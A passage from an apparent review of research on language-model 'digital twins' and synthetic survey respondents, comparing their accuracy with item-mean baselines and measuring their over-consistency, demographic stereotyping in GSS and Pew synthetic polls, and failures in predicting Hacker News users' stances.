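Ahn and colleagues then tested the item mean in the same way as the models, on four data sets. They divided the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers from the mean of the other four, so nobody's own answer contributed to their prediction. For the models, they used predictions that earlier researchers had released or generated predictions with those researchers' models.

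| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia's new studies, 133 items | GPT-4.1 (2025) | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.44% |
| *Twin-2K-500*, 17 tasks | GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.28% |
| American National Election Studies, 4 items | GPT-3 (2020) | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, 40 experiments | Socrates (2025) | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.83% |

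The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four comparisons. The rows define accuracy somewhat differently, so only figures in the same row can be compared, and the last column covers fewer items in some rows. When the score depends on the average distance from the real answer, guessing an item's median does at least as well as guessing its mean, and usually better.

The comparison favors the item mean, which is calculated from other people's answers to the same question, because the model had none of those answers. Still, the result means that an accuracy score in the 70s is no evidence that a model has captured what is distinctive about any individual.

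This also explains why two studies of the Columbia participants seem to contradict each other. The twins did well when Toubia and colleagues compared their accuracy with the participants' own retest accuracy, but badly when Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the retest comparison, the twins reach 89.0% of retest accuracy and the item mean reaches 92.6%.

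Correlations across questions have the same weakness. For 1,567 of the Columbia participants, Ahn and colleagues correlated the twin's answers with the person's answers across all the questions that person had answered. The average correlation was 0.350. It rose to 0.415 when they replaced the twin's answers with the mean of everyone else's answers.

The predictions do contain some personal information, as the person-swap test in the first section showed for GPT-4.1. Most of GPT-3's 10.77%, which is higher than GPT-4.1's 4.44%, comes from two of the four items, party identification and ideology. On patriotism, GPT-3 scored 0.05%. Party and ideology are closely linked in the United States, so a backstory that mentions one reveals much about the other.

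Ahn and colleagues did not rescore the predictions of Park and colleagues' interview agents, but there is reason to think these would do better than the predictions they did rescore. The average answer to a question is the same whatever a person said in an interview, so it can't explain why agents given transcripts beat agents given demographics by 14 points. The transcripts might still have helped by improving the model's estimates of how Americans in general answer, as strangers' records improved the population estimates in Wang, Shan and Ku's tests. Giving each agent a stranger's interview would show how much of the 14 points depends on having the right person's interview.

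### Missing information or unused information

GPT-4.1-mini recovered a tenth of the person-by-item signal overall, but the share varied widely by type of question. It recovered roughly a quarter of the signal on the ten items, out of 49, that asked participants how much they supported particular policies. It recovered very little on another ten that asked them to estimate public support for the same policies. On the remaining 29, mostly from experiments on judgement and choice, it recovered less than 1%, although people's answers to these items were also fairly stable.

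A plausible reason is that a persona helps only when something in it is related to the question. A person's demographics and general outlook are related to their support for a policy, but only weakly to how they will answer a probability puzzle. Political answers aren't always easier to predict, though, since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for the few political outcomes in their new studies.

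The comparison can't show whether the personas lacked the information or the model failed to use it. Ahn and colleagues partly checked this with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that limits the weight given to any one predictor. They trained it on the records behind the personas and on other participants' answers to the target item. The regression's de-meaned R² was 15.35% on *Twin-2K-500* and 9.00% on the Columbia studies, compared with 5.28% and 4.44% for the language models.

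The records therefore contain two to three times as much usable signal as the models extracted from them. But the regression could learn from other people's answers which records matter for each question, while a language model without those answers has to infer this from its training. Even with other people's answers, the regression reached only a quarter of the 61.2% ceiling on *Twin-2K-500*, so much of the signal is probably either missing from the records or too hard for a simple method to extract.

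The share recovered is less certain for the Columbia studies because participants answered those questions only once. Ahn and colleagues assumed that these answers were as stable as those in *Twin-2K-500*, which had a retest correlation of 0.612, and estimated that GPT-4.1 recovered 9% of the person-by-item signal. If the correlation were 0.40, there would be less stable signal to recover, and the same predictions would have recovered about 16% of it.

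### Richer personas, other models and fine-tuning

Adding personal data improved the predictions in the Columbia studies, starting from a very low level. De-meaned R² for GPT-4.1 at temperature zero was 0.10% with no personal information, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full persona. Demographics alone recovered 3.11 percentage points of variance through the question-specific (person-by-item) signal, and the full persona raised this only to 4.31. So nearly three quarters of what looks like knowledge of a person's particular views was available from 14 facts about the groups that person belongs to.

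Other models given full personas did no better. GPT-5 scored 2.19%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.81%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.14% and DeepSeek 3.44%. GPT-4.1 scored 3.05% at its default temperature, so some of the difference may come from randomness in the answers. On *Twin-2K-500*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 6.21%, about a tenth of the ceiling. All of these models date from 2025, and Ahn and colleagues did not rescore any from 2026.

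Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the task, can widen the spread of its predictions while reducing the person-by-item signal it recovers. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Columbia participants' earlier answers, then used it to predict the same people's new answers. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, a large improvement by the usual check for under-dispersion. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.31 points to 1.71. Toubia and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini shows the same pattern on *Twin-2K-500*, where recovery fell from 5.67 points to 0.52.

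The fine-tuned models' answers varied more, but the additional variation had little to do with the people they represented. If both versions of GPT-4.1 got the item means right, the formula in the previous section would put the original's squared error roughly 13% above the error from predicting the mean for everyone, and the fine-tuned version's almost 60% above it. The item means also got worse after fine-tuning. Their correlation with the human item means fell from 0.77 to 0.59 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.70 to 0.29 for GPT-4.1-mini.

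These were small training efforts, and Peng and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less well. For Socrates, a more serious attempt, Akaash Kolluri and colleagues collected 210 social science experiments with more than 400,000 participants and trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on 170 of them. They trained one version to reproduce participants' answers and another on pairs of answers, one preferred over the other, using direct preference optimization.

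| Model | De-meaned R², 170 training experiments | De-meaned R², 40 held-out experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, trained to reproduce answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, trained on preferred answers | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

On the experiments used in training, both versions of Socrates were clearly better at telling people apart than GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model without that training, but the advantage disappeared on new experiments. For the version trained to reproduce answers, the correlation between its average answer to each item and the human average also fell, from 0.905 on the training experiments to 0.496 on new ones.

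Socrates did improve on its developers' main measure. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that Socrates matched the distribution of answers in unseen experiments about 13% better than GPT-4o did. A model can therefore learn from millions of human answers to describe a new population better without getting better at identifying who in it holds which view. Fitting a model to one user, which a later section discusses, also requires identifying which views that user holds.

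### When more data about a person helps

Kinzinger and Hartmann's own study is more encouraging about personal data. They built digital twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed German households since 1984. For each participant, they had 38 demographic facts, 728 other answers that could go into the persona and 183 answers held back for testing. They ran three open-weight models, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, and gave them increasing amounts of this personal data in steps. The results below are for Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode on and the person's earlier answers presented as a dialogue.

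| Data in the persona | Accuracy | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.717 | 0.299 |
| Plus a quarter of the other answers | 0.707 | 0.359 |
| Plus half | 0.735 | 0.468 |
| Plus three quarters | 0.753 | 0.565 |
| Plus all 728 | 0.767 | 0.590 |

Averaged over all three models and all ways of building the prompt, accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points and correlation by 0.22 when the twins' personas went from demographics alone to the full data. Including three quarters of the answers was enough for about four fifths of the gain in accuracy and almost all of the gain in correlation. Adding the last quarter lowered the correlation in one Gemma 4 setting.

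An across-person correlation of 0.590 is about three times the Columbia figure and accounts for roughly a third of the differences between people, compared with about 4% for Columbia's. A model can't raise this correlation by learning the average answer to each question, so these twins did capture something about individuals.

The difference probably comes more from the questions than from the models. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose their test questions at random from the same survey as the persona, and many concern the facts of a person's life. About 22% were about migration and integration, 16% about housing and household services, and 15% about employment. Only 4% were about attitudes, values and personality. Somebody's answers about their job and household help to predict their other answers on the same subjects. Columbia's participants took part in new studies on subjects that their personas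 barely covered. The German result fits Ahn and colleagues' account well, but it is little evidence of how well a model can predict somebody's stance on a question unlike any they have answered before.

Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked the 728 questions by how evenly people's answers were spread over the options, on the theory that a question everybody answers alike reveals little about anyone. They found no detectable difference between adding questions in that order and adding them at random. This can be consistent with Zhang and Ma's finding, described in the previous section, that a small set of relevant data did nearly as well as all of it, because a question can divide people evenly and still be irrelevant to the answer one wants to predict. If relevance matters most, adding more questions helps because it raises the chance that one of them is relevant. Kinzinger and Hartmann did not test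 selection by relevance.

Presenting the earlier answers as a dialogue instead of a prose summary improved average accuracy by 6.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.2 for Ministral 3, but by only 0.8 for Qwen 3. The dialogue took nearly three times as much text. The summaries left out how strongly people agreed or disagreed. For example, when one woman chose the lowest of six options for whether she gets annoyed when others take attention away from her, the summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed. Correlation barely changed, which suggests that the lost detail affected how strongly the twins answered more than how they ranked relative to one another.

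Kinzinger and Hartmann did not compare their twins with item means. The closest baseline they tested was Qwen 3 without personal data, which had an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.66. The same model with full data and no reasoning mode reached 0.762, a gain of almost 11 points, compared with 1.4 for Columbia's twins. But a model's guess at the typical answer is a weaker baseline than the real average, so the gain over item means would probably be smaller.

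Going from demographics to the full persona improved accuracy by 8.6 points on the third of test questions that the model answered least accurately without personal data, and by 2.2 points on the third it answered most accurately, where accuracy was already close to 90%. Personal data therefore helped most on questions where the model's default answer was often wrong, and a test made up mostly of easy questions would understate this benefit.

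### Answers that are too consistent

People are not consistent even within a single questionnaire, and someone who enjoys their work may still dread Monday mornings. Language models tend to answer more consistently. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and open-weight developers with 263 Lithuanian employees, who had answered 68 questions about their engagement, their performance and their attitudes to change at work. The models were given profiles of real employees from the survey and answered as those employees.

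A single human respondent's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for a single simulated respondent. The models usually got the direction of relationships right, such as the one between engagement and performance, but their answers to related questions agreed too closely. This can mislead researchers, who normally treat such agreement as a good sign. A simple classifier could separate the simulated respondents from the real ones almost perfectly. Neither telling the models to avoid the bias nor showing them examples of real people's answers eliminated the difference.

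This kind of error would be easy to miss in an assistant that predicts its user's views. If the assistant learns that the user is sceptical of new technology, it may predict scepticism about every new tool. The predictions will look like a coherent description of a person, but they will miss the person-by-item signal, which consists of exceptions like the one new tool the user loves.

Models also repeat their answers more consistently than people do. People's answers in *Twin-2K-500* varied a good deal when they were asked the same questions again, but a model at temperature zero always chooses its most probable answer, so the same prompt produces nearly the same answer each time. If a developer tests a digital twin by asking it the same question twice, matching answers reflect the model's settings and provide no information about the person.

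Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared the models with statistical methods that use no language model. They combined several measures of resemblance to the human data into one score. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89, and the best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, which generates artificial answers by copying the averages, spreads and correlations in other respondents' data, scored 0.82. They then trained a regression on the models' simulated respondents and used it to predict outcomes for real employees. Its average R² was −0.14, worse than predicting the mean for everyone. The same regression trained on real people's answers reached 0.28.

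## Demographic stereotyping in the General Social Survey and in Pew's synthetic polls

A person's answers differ from the average partly in ways shared by similar people. Democrats answer some questions differently from Republicans, and graduates differently from people who left school early. A model given somebody's party or education can use these differences, but it can also exaggerate them, as the Columbia twins did with liberals' support for regulating surcharges. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured how much several models exaggerate these differences, using an index that compares the models with real people.

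### How much a group label explains

Suppose that everybody in a survey belongs to one of several groups. The variance of their answers then splits into two parts. Between-group variance reflects how far the groups' average answers are from the overall average, and within-group variance reflects how far people are from the average of their own group. The share of the total that lies between groups is η² (eta squared):

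$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{between-group variance}}{\text{between-group variance} + \text{within-group variance}}$$

It is 0 if all groups have the same average, and 1 if everybody in a group gives the same answer but the groups differ. The stereotyping index is the model's η² minus that of real people:

$$\Delta\eta^2 = \eta^2_{\text{model}} - \eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

A positive index means that the model stereotypes.

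Critics of simulated respondents say that models make everyone sound alike and that they exaggerate the differences between groups. These complaints seem to conflict, but an example with made-up numbers shows how a model can do both.

| | Real people | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-group variance | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Within-group variance | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variance | 10 | 2.5 | 2 |
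| Share explained by the label | 10% | 60% | 50% |

Model A's predictions have a quarter of the variance in the real data, so it predicts that people are more alike than they are. It also exaggerates the differences between groups, and the group label explains 60% of the variation in its predictions, compared with 10% in the real data.

Most of that increase comes from the variation within groups that Model A loses. Model B gets the differences between groups exactly right, and its label still explains 50%. A high index can therefore mean that a model exaggerates the differences between groups, or only that it fails to distinguish between members of a group. Model B would still predict the typical member of each group correctly, but Model A would not.

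### Four models and ten survey questions

Chen and colleagues used 10 attitude questions from the 2016–2024 rounds of the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They tested two open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and two from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). For the General Social Survey, the persona included the person's age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party, but none of their other answers.

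The researchers sampled about 100 respondents per question and ran each prompt twice. They used two styles of prompt, one to predict which answer a specific respondent would choose and one to estimate the probability of each possible answer.

They compared the models with four predictors that use no language model, each fitted to half of the real respondents and tested on people from the other half. The simplest predicts the most common answer for everybody. A lookup table predicts the most common answer among people with the same degree, race, sex and political views, and uses broader groups when it has fewer than 20 such people. The other two are logistic regression, which learns a weight for each characteristic, and a random forest, which combines 300 decision trees.

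In the General Social Survey results below, a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the person's answer exactly. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for single answers and the second is for probabilities.

| Predictor | Correct answers | Median stereotyping index |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 62.2% | – |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | – |
| Random forest | 58.3% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% / 58.9% | 0.081 / 0.104 |
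| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% / 58.3% | 0.048 / 0.059 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% / 58.2% | 0.051 / 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% / 50.9% | 0.026 / 0.026 |

No model did better than the lookup table. As with the item mean in the previous section, the comparison favours the conventional methods, because they learned from other people's answers to the same question. But the General Social Survey is old and widely discussed, so the models' training data probably included a good deal about its results.

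On the World Values Survey, the lookup table was right 38.8% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 only 23.6% when giving single answers. These figures greatly overstate the gap, because most of the questions have ten possible answers and a near miss counts as wrong. Sonnet's predictions were off by 1.84 scale points on average, compared with 1.74 for the lookup table.

The models exaggerate the influence of political views most. One question asks whether it is best for everybody when men have careers and women look after the household. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real answers to it, and 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. They also explain about 1.5% of the variation in real answers about confidence in banks, and up to about 67% in the models' answers. The real share with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories,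 from extremely liberal to extremely conservative.

These are extreme cases. The median index on the American questions is between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and prompt. The median covers only three of the ten questions, including the gender-role and bank questions, because η² can only be calculated for answers that can be put in order.

Even the median may be too high, because in a small sample some groups will have higher averages than others by chance. If *n* people fall at random into *k* groups, the label explains (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of the variation on average, which is about 6% for seven political categories and 100 people. Chen and colleagues calculated the human η² from thousands of respondents, which makes this effect negligible, but they calculated the model's from about 100 respondents with two answers each and describe no correction. Depending on how closely the two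 answers agree, chance alone could add 0.03 to 0.06 to the index for political views, about as much as the typical result. The inflation could be larger for the World Values Survey, where about 90 respondents per question would leave very few for each country.

Chance can't explain an increase from 10% to 60%, or from 1.5% to 67%. A model asked for one answer should choose the likeliest, and doing so for every member of a group removes the variation within it. That may explain part of the result on gender roles. It doesn't explain the result on banks well, because political groups differ so little there that the most common answer is probably the same in nearly all of them. A model that always chose the most common answer would give almost everyone the same one, and politics would explain almost none of the variation. To reach 67%, the model must predict a political divide that hardly exists.

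The larger model in each family usually had the higher index. Sonnet scored above Haiku, and the large Llama scored above the small one for single answers. This may be because weaker models use the persona less. The small Llama had a low index but also the worst accuracy, so a low index alone isn't a sign of quality.

### Pew's synthetic polls

A model might stereotype people less if it knew some of their opinions as well as seven demographic facts. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, gave its digital twins much more information. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that the researchers built one twin for each member of its American Trends Panel, a randomly recruited panel of US adults. Each persona included demographics, religious attendance, ideology, past votes and 71 answers from a 2025 survey on political values. GPT-5.1, acting as a social scientist, then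 wrote an "expert reflection" on each person that inferred things the profile did not directly state.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, answered as the twins. Pew gave the model one question at a time and added each answer to the prompt for the next question. Every twin received the questions in the same order and language as its human counterpart. Pew repeated its January, March and April 2026 surveys this way, with 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 twins respectively. It ran the twins after people had finished answering, so that it could simulate only the panellists who had completed each survey.

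Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that, over nearly 300 questions, the percentages from the twins differed from the real ones by an average of 12 points, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. According to Pew Research Center, the average error was 15.1 points for Black adults and 12.5 for white adults. It was 16.1 for Republicans and 13.6 for Democrats, including people who lean towards either party.

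The errors for both parties are larger than the 12.4 points for the whole sample. This can only happen if the two parties' errors often go in opposite directions and partly cancel out when Pew combines them. Men and women show no such pattern, with errors of 12.4 and 12.6 points. A pollster who checked only the national figures would underestimate the error for each party.

A question about billionaires shows how the errors arise. Asked whether it is good or bad for the country that some people have more than a billion dollars, 45% of real Democrats said it was bad and another 45% said it was neither. Among their twins, 86% said it was bad. Among Republicans, 14% of real people and 9% of twins said it was bad. The gap between the parties was therefore 31 points among real people and 77 points among twins. If the two parties were equally large, party would explain about 12% of the variation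 in whether real people said it was bad, and 59% of the variation among twins. These figures are close to those for real people and Model A in the made-up example.

Ethnicity had a similar effect. Of real Hispanic adults, 42% said they were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 25% of other adults. Among the twins, the figures were 97% and 22%. Of the Hispanic twins, 72% considered it extremely important for schools to teach Spanish, compared with 32% of real Hispanic adults.

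The expert reflections may have made this worse, since they required a model to infer from a profile what the person was probably like. But Pew's main results all come from twins with reflections, so they don't show how much difference the reflections made.

### Answers that nobody gave

Some of the twins' errors flatten the differences between people without stereotyping groups. When asked whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them, 98% of the twins answered China. According to Pew Research Center, 42% of real people did, while 24% said both countries benefit equally, 19% weren't sure and 10% said the United States. Party and race can't explain much of the variation in the twins' answers, because there is hardly any.

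On 47% of the questions, at least one answer was chosen by no twin, although people chose every answer in the human surveys. The missing answers were often at the ends of a scale. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less a night, or ten hours or more, though 7% of people did. Asked how often they had trouble falling asleep, 77% of the twins answered "some days", compared with 36% of people.

Pew had chosen twins partly because each one answers separately, which can show variation between people. But thousands of separate answers from the same model will still be nearly identical if the model assigns the highest probability to the same answer for everyone, as it apparently did for trade with China.

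The errors depended on which model was used. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.1 on the January survey, where their average errors were 11.4 and 13.3 points. With GPT-5.1, 100% of the twins were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70% with Opus and a real figure of 69%. But on whether there are clear solutions to most big issues facing the country, GPT-5.1 was within a point and Opus was 31 points too low. Pew Research Center's *Different models get different questions correct* lists the questions on which each model's average error was 5 points or less, and the two lists barely overlap. A model that does well on one set of questions may therefore not do well on another.

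Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the twins' approval was 46% both times. The twins got Democrats almost right, and nearly all of the error was among Republicans. In both surveys, 88% of Republican twins approved, compared with 72% of real Republicans in January and 69% in April. Outdated knowledge could explain some errors, but probably not this one, because real Republican approval was never above 84% in any of the polls Pew lists since the start of Trump's second term. The 88% figure seems to reflect a stereotype of what Republicans think.

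All of these comparisons are between populations. Pew reports how many twins and how many people gave each answer, but not how often a twin's answer matched its own panellist's. A large difference still sets a minimum on how many twins were wrong about the person they represent. If 98% of twins and 42% of people choose China, at least 56% of the twins must be wrong. In the same way, at least 41% of the Democratic twins gave the wrong answer about billionaires, and at least 55% of the Hispanic twins gave the wrong answer about the World Cup.

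We can infer much less about individual predictions from a small difference. When 70% of Opus's twins and 69% of people are dissatisfied with the country, the twins could match their own panellists in anywhere from 39% to 99% of cases, depending on which twins are dissatisfied.

### Stereotypes about inkblots

Surveys ask about subjects on which groups have well-known views, so it is hard to tell whether a model exaggerates a real difference or invents one. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) instead used four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, which have no established meaning. 300 people looked at four of the pictures and named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each one brought to mind. For each of five pairs of groups, another 300 people predicted what members of those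 groups would say. The pairs included Republicans and Democrats, men and women, and introverts and extroverts.

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B, both from 2024, did the same two tasks. In the first, the researchers told the model that it was, for example, a Republican. In the second, they asked it what Republicans and Democrats would say. They then had a language model guess which group each set of words came from. These are the results for Republicans and Democrats when GPT-4o mini did the guessing. Chance is 50%.

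| Source of the words | Own associations | Predictions about the groups |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 64.0% | 79.3% |

People's political party made no detectable difference to what they saw in the pictures. People still expected some difference, and GPT-4o mini predicted a much larger one. Its predictions for introverts and extroverts were almost perfectly separable (99.9%), compared with 77.1% for people's predictions.

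Zhao and colleagues call the human pattern "stereotype exaggeration" because people's predictions stayed fairly close in meaning to what people actually saw. They call the models' pattern "stereotype hallucination" because the models predicted different ideas that had little connection to anyone's real associations.

The contrast between people and models is probably less sharp than these names suggest. The researchers falsely told the people making predictions that research had found significant group differences, which encouraged them to look for some. A language model that guesses groups from its own stereotypes may also miss real differences that don't fit those stereotypes, so the 49.3% figure doesn't prove that Republicans and Democrats see the same things. Both models were also small and are now old.

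GPT-4o mini gave much the same associations when told to be a Republican as when told to be a Democrat, but it produced the stereotypes when asked what a group would say. Chen and colleagues' prompt is closer to the second task because it asks for a prediction about somebody with a certain demographic profile. An assistant's guess about its user is also closer to the second task.

Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a person's own associations with three pictures, without demographics, and asked it to predict that person's associations with a fourth. Its predictions for different people were still far more alike than the people's real associations. But they were about as similar across groups as within them, so in this test the model understated the differences between individuals rather than inventing differences between groups. The paper's abstract says that the stereotypes persisted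 even after training on participants' data. That claims more than this result supports, because the researchers put the data in the prompt instead of training the model on it, and the group differences largely disappeared.

### Opinions that go together too well

Stereotyping also affects which opinions a model predicts the same person will hold. Somebody may want stricter gun laws and also favour the death penalty. A model that treats every political opinion as a consequence of being liberal or conservative will rarely predict such combinations.

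In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) looked for this in 28 language models by comparing their answers with those in the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured constraint, or how well one opinion can be predicted from the others. One measure was the share of variation along the single dimension that best summarizes all the answers.

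Constraint was substantially higher in the models than among people. The models put too much weight on the main dimension and lacked some of the weaker patterns in people's answers. When Barrie and Cerina removed the part of the answers explained by demographic traits, constraint fell far more in the models than in people, so much of the models' excess constraint came from demographics. For example, a persona described as a conservative would give conservative answers throughout.

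Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's simulated employees, described in the previous section, were also too consistent, but Barrie and Cerina's result identifies one source of this consistency. Asking a model more questions about the same persona may therefore add little, because if all the answers follow from the same few traits, later answers repeat what the first few showed.

### Moving the error to other people

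Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested whether demographic personas, despite these drawbacks, at least improve predictions. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, they ran 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey with and without a description of the respondent, covering eight characteristics such as age, income, religion and occupation.

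The description barely changed accuracy overall. Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, chose the respondent's exact answer 37.0% of the time without it and 36.6% with it. Qwen3 4B, from 2025, did so 39.1% of the time without it and 39.8% with it. Random guesses would have been right 27.3% of the time.

Llama's overall accuracy changed little because it rose for some groups and fell for others. It rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for people with low incomes and fell from 37.9% to 36.7% for people with medium incomes. It also rose for people with the least education and fell for those with the most. In this case the description made accuracy more equal across groups, mainly by raising it for people whose answers the model had predicted badly, but it also lowered accuracy for a larger group.

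The shifts are small, and the largest occurred in groups of about a dozen people, where chance could easily produce them. Qwen improved slightly for most groups. Both models are also much less capable than today's. The study is therefore weak evidence about which groups gain or lose, but it does show that accuracy can change for particular groups while the average stays the same. A developer who adds demographic information to an assistant should compare its accuracy for each group before and after.

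The wording of a persona can also affect predictions. When Chen and colleagues presented the same demographic facts as a sentence instead of a list, about 9% of the two Claude models' predictions for the General Social Survey changed. Reversing the order of the possible answers changed about 10%, while repeating the same prompt changed only 1 to 3%.

### Group membership as evidence

One can object that group membership is legitimate evidence. If Hispanic adults are more likely to follow the World Cup, a predictor that ignored whether someone is Hispanic would do worse. The lookup table in Chen and colleagues' study uses only group membership, and no language model beat it.

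The objection is right as far as it goes, but it justifies only a prediction as strong as the evidence. Take two equally large groups whose averages lie a distance *d* above and below the overall average, and let *W* be the variance within groups. A model gets the overall average right but multiplies the difference between the groups by *c*. If it predicts these exaggerated averages for everyone, then

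$$\text{mean squared error} = W + (c-1)^2 d^2$$

Predicting the overall average for everybody gives *W* + *d*². Using the group therefore helps as long as *c* is below 2, and helps most when *c* is 1. At 2 it makes no difference, and above 2 the model would do better by predicting the overall average.

Language models sometimes greatly exaggerate differences between groups. Chen and colleagues compared the groups with the largest and smallest shares of people at the high end of the answer scale. When Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the median difference was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Small samples probably inflate these figures, but they can't explain some of the largest errors. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real answers differed by less than 5 points between levels of education,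 while the model's differed by 74. In Pew's synthetic polls, the difference between the parties on billionaires was 2.5 times the real one, and the difference between Hispanic and other adults on the World Cup was more than four times the real one.

Knowing that someone is Hispanic is a good reason to raise the estimated chance that they follow the World Cup from 25% to 42%, but not to 97%. An assistant that assumed its Hispanic users follow the tournament would be wrong about more than half of them.

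Keeping the estimate as a probability avoids part of this problem. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of single answers, the models matched the overall distribution of answers in the General Social Survey much better. Sonnet 4.6 also came close to the lookup table on log-loss, which penalizes giving a low probability to the person's actual answer. It scored 0.84 to the table's 0.81 (lower is better), but its stereotyping index did not fall. Even so, an assistant that puts the chance that its user follows the World Cup at 42% has a reason to ask, which it would not have if it put the chance at 97%.

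## Stances of Hacker News users: where more computation and training fail

An assistant might avoid some of these stereotypes by relying on what its user has written instead of on the user's demographic group. A developer can also try to improve the predictions by having the model produce several answers and choose among them, or by training it on the task. Both approaches have worked well in mathematics and programming. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, tested them on users of Hacker News, a discussion website about technology. The model had to predict a user's stance in a new discussion from what that user had written in earlier ones. Random guesses would be right about 17% of the time, and none of the methods got much above 28%.

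### Building the test

The test, Stance-Bench, consists of 2,499 predictions about 500 users. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, read each discussion, identified the central question and listed the stances people might take on it. In an invented example about office attendance, the stances might include leaving the decision to employers, giving staff a right to work from home, and letting each team decide. Each discussion has between four and ten stances, with an average of about six.

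GPT-5.5 drafted each list without seeing the comments of the users whose stances the models would predict. The researchers then used generative AI to label those users' stances from their comments, and checked whether the lists covered the positions people had taken. When a list had a gap, they revised it for the whole discussion instead of tailoring it to one user.

For each prediction, the model's persona consisted of the user's eight most recent labelled discussions, each with the question, the stance the user took, the stances they did not take and what they wrote. The model also saw the new discussion, from which the researchers had removed all comments by the 500 users. It then wrote the comment it expected from the user and named the stance, but the researchers scored only the stance.

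The main results cover 781 predictions about 243 users whom the researchers had set aside for testing. Accuracy is the share of predictions that name the right stance, with no credit for near misses because the stances have no order. The researchers also report macro F1, the average F1 score over all stances that at least one test user held, which gives rare stances as much weight as popular ones. The F1 score for a stance is the harmonic mean of the share of predictions of that stance that are right and the share of people holding it whom the model identifies.

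Accuracy and macro F1 can differ a lot. Suppose five people in a discussion hold one stance, two hold another and one holds a third. Predicting the most popular stance for all eight gives an accuracy of 62.5% but a macro F1 of only 26%, because two of the three stances score zero. Macro F1 is also noisy in this study. The 781 predictions are spread over 497 stances, on average fewer than two people per stance, so a single prediction can move a stance's score from 0 to 1.

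Stance-Bench records every candidate answer as well as the final choice, because a wrong prediction can arise in two ways. Either the model never produced the right stance, or it produced the right stance and then chose another. Coverage is the share of cases in which the right stance is among the candidates. Accuracy is then a product:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{share of covered cases in which the right stance is chosen}$$

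More varied candidates can raise coverage, but they do nothing for a model that can't recognize the right one.

### Four samples, one opinion

A common way to use more computation on a question is to ask a model several times and take the most frequent answer. Zhao and colleagues adapted a version of this from AlphaCode, a system for writing programs. The model wrote four comments independently, and the most frequent stance became the prediction. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model from 2026, the four comments contained only 1.29 different stances on average. The right stance was among them for 33.9% of the predictions, so in about two thirds of cases no way of choosing among them could have succeeded. The final accuracy was 27.5%, the same as asking once.

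The researchers call this incorrect consensus. Coverage was similarly low, at 31.4%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, also from 2026. Coverage was higher, at 45.6%, for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, but voting raised its accuracy only from 26.9% to 27.5%.

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference (2025)* explains why voting has this limit. As the number of samples grows, the winner converges on the model's most likely answer. Suppose a model gives the user's actual stance a probability of 40% and another stance 60%. More computation then makes the model's answer more consistent but less often correct. A single sample is right 40% of the time, the majority of three samples 35%, and the majority of 25 samples about 15%.

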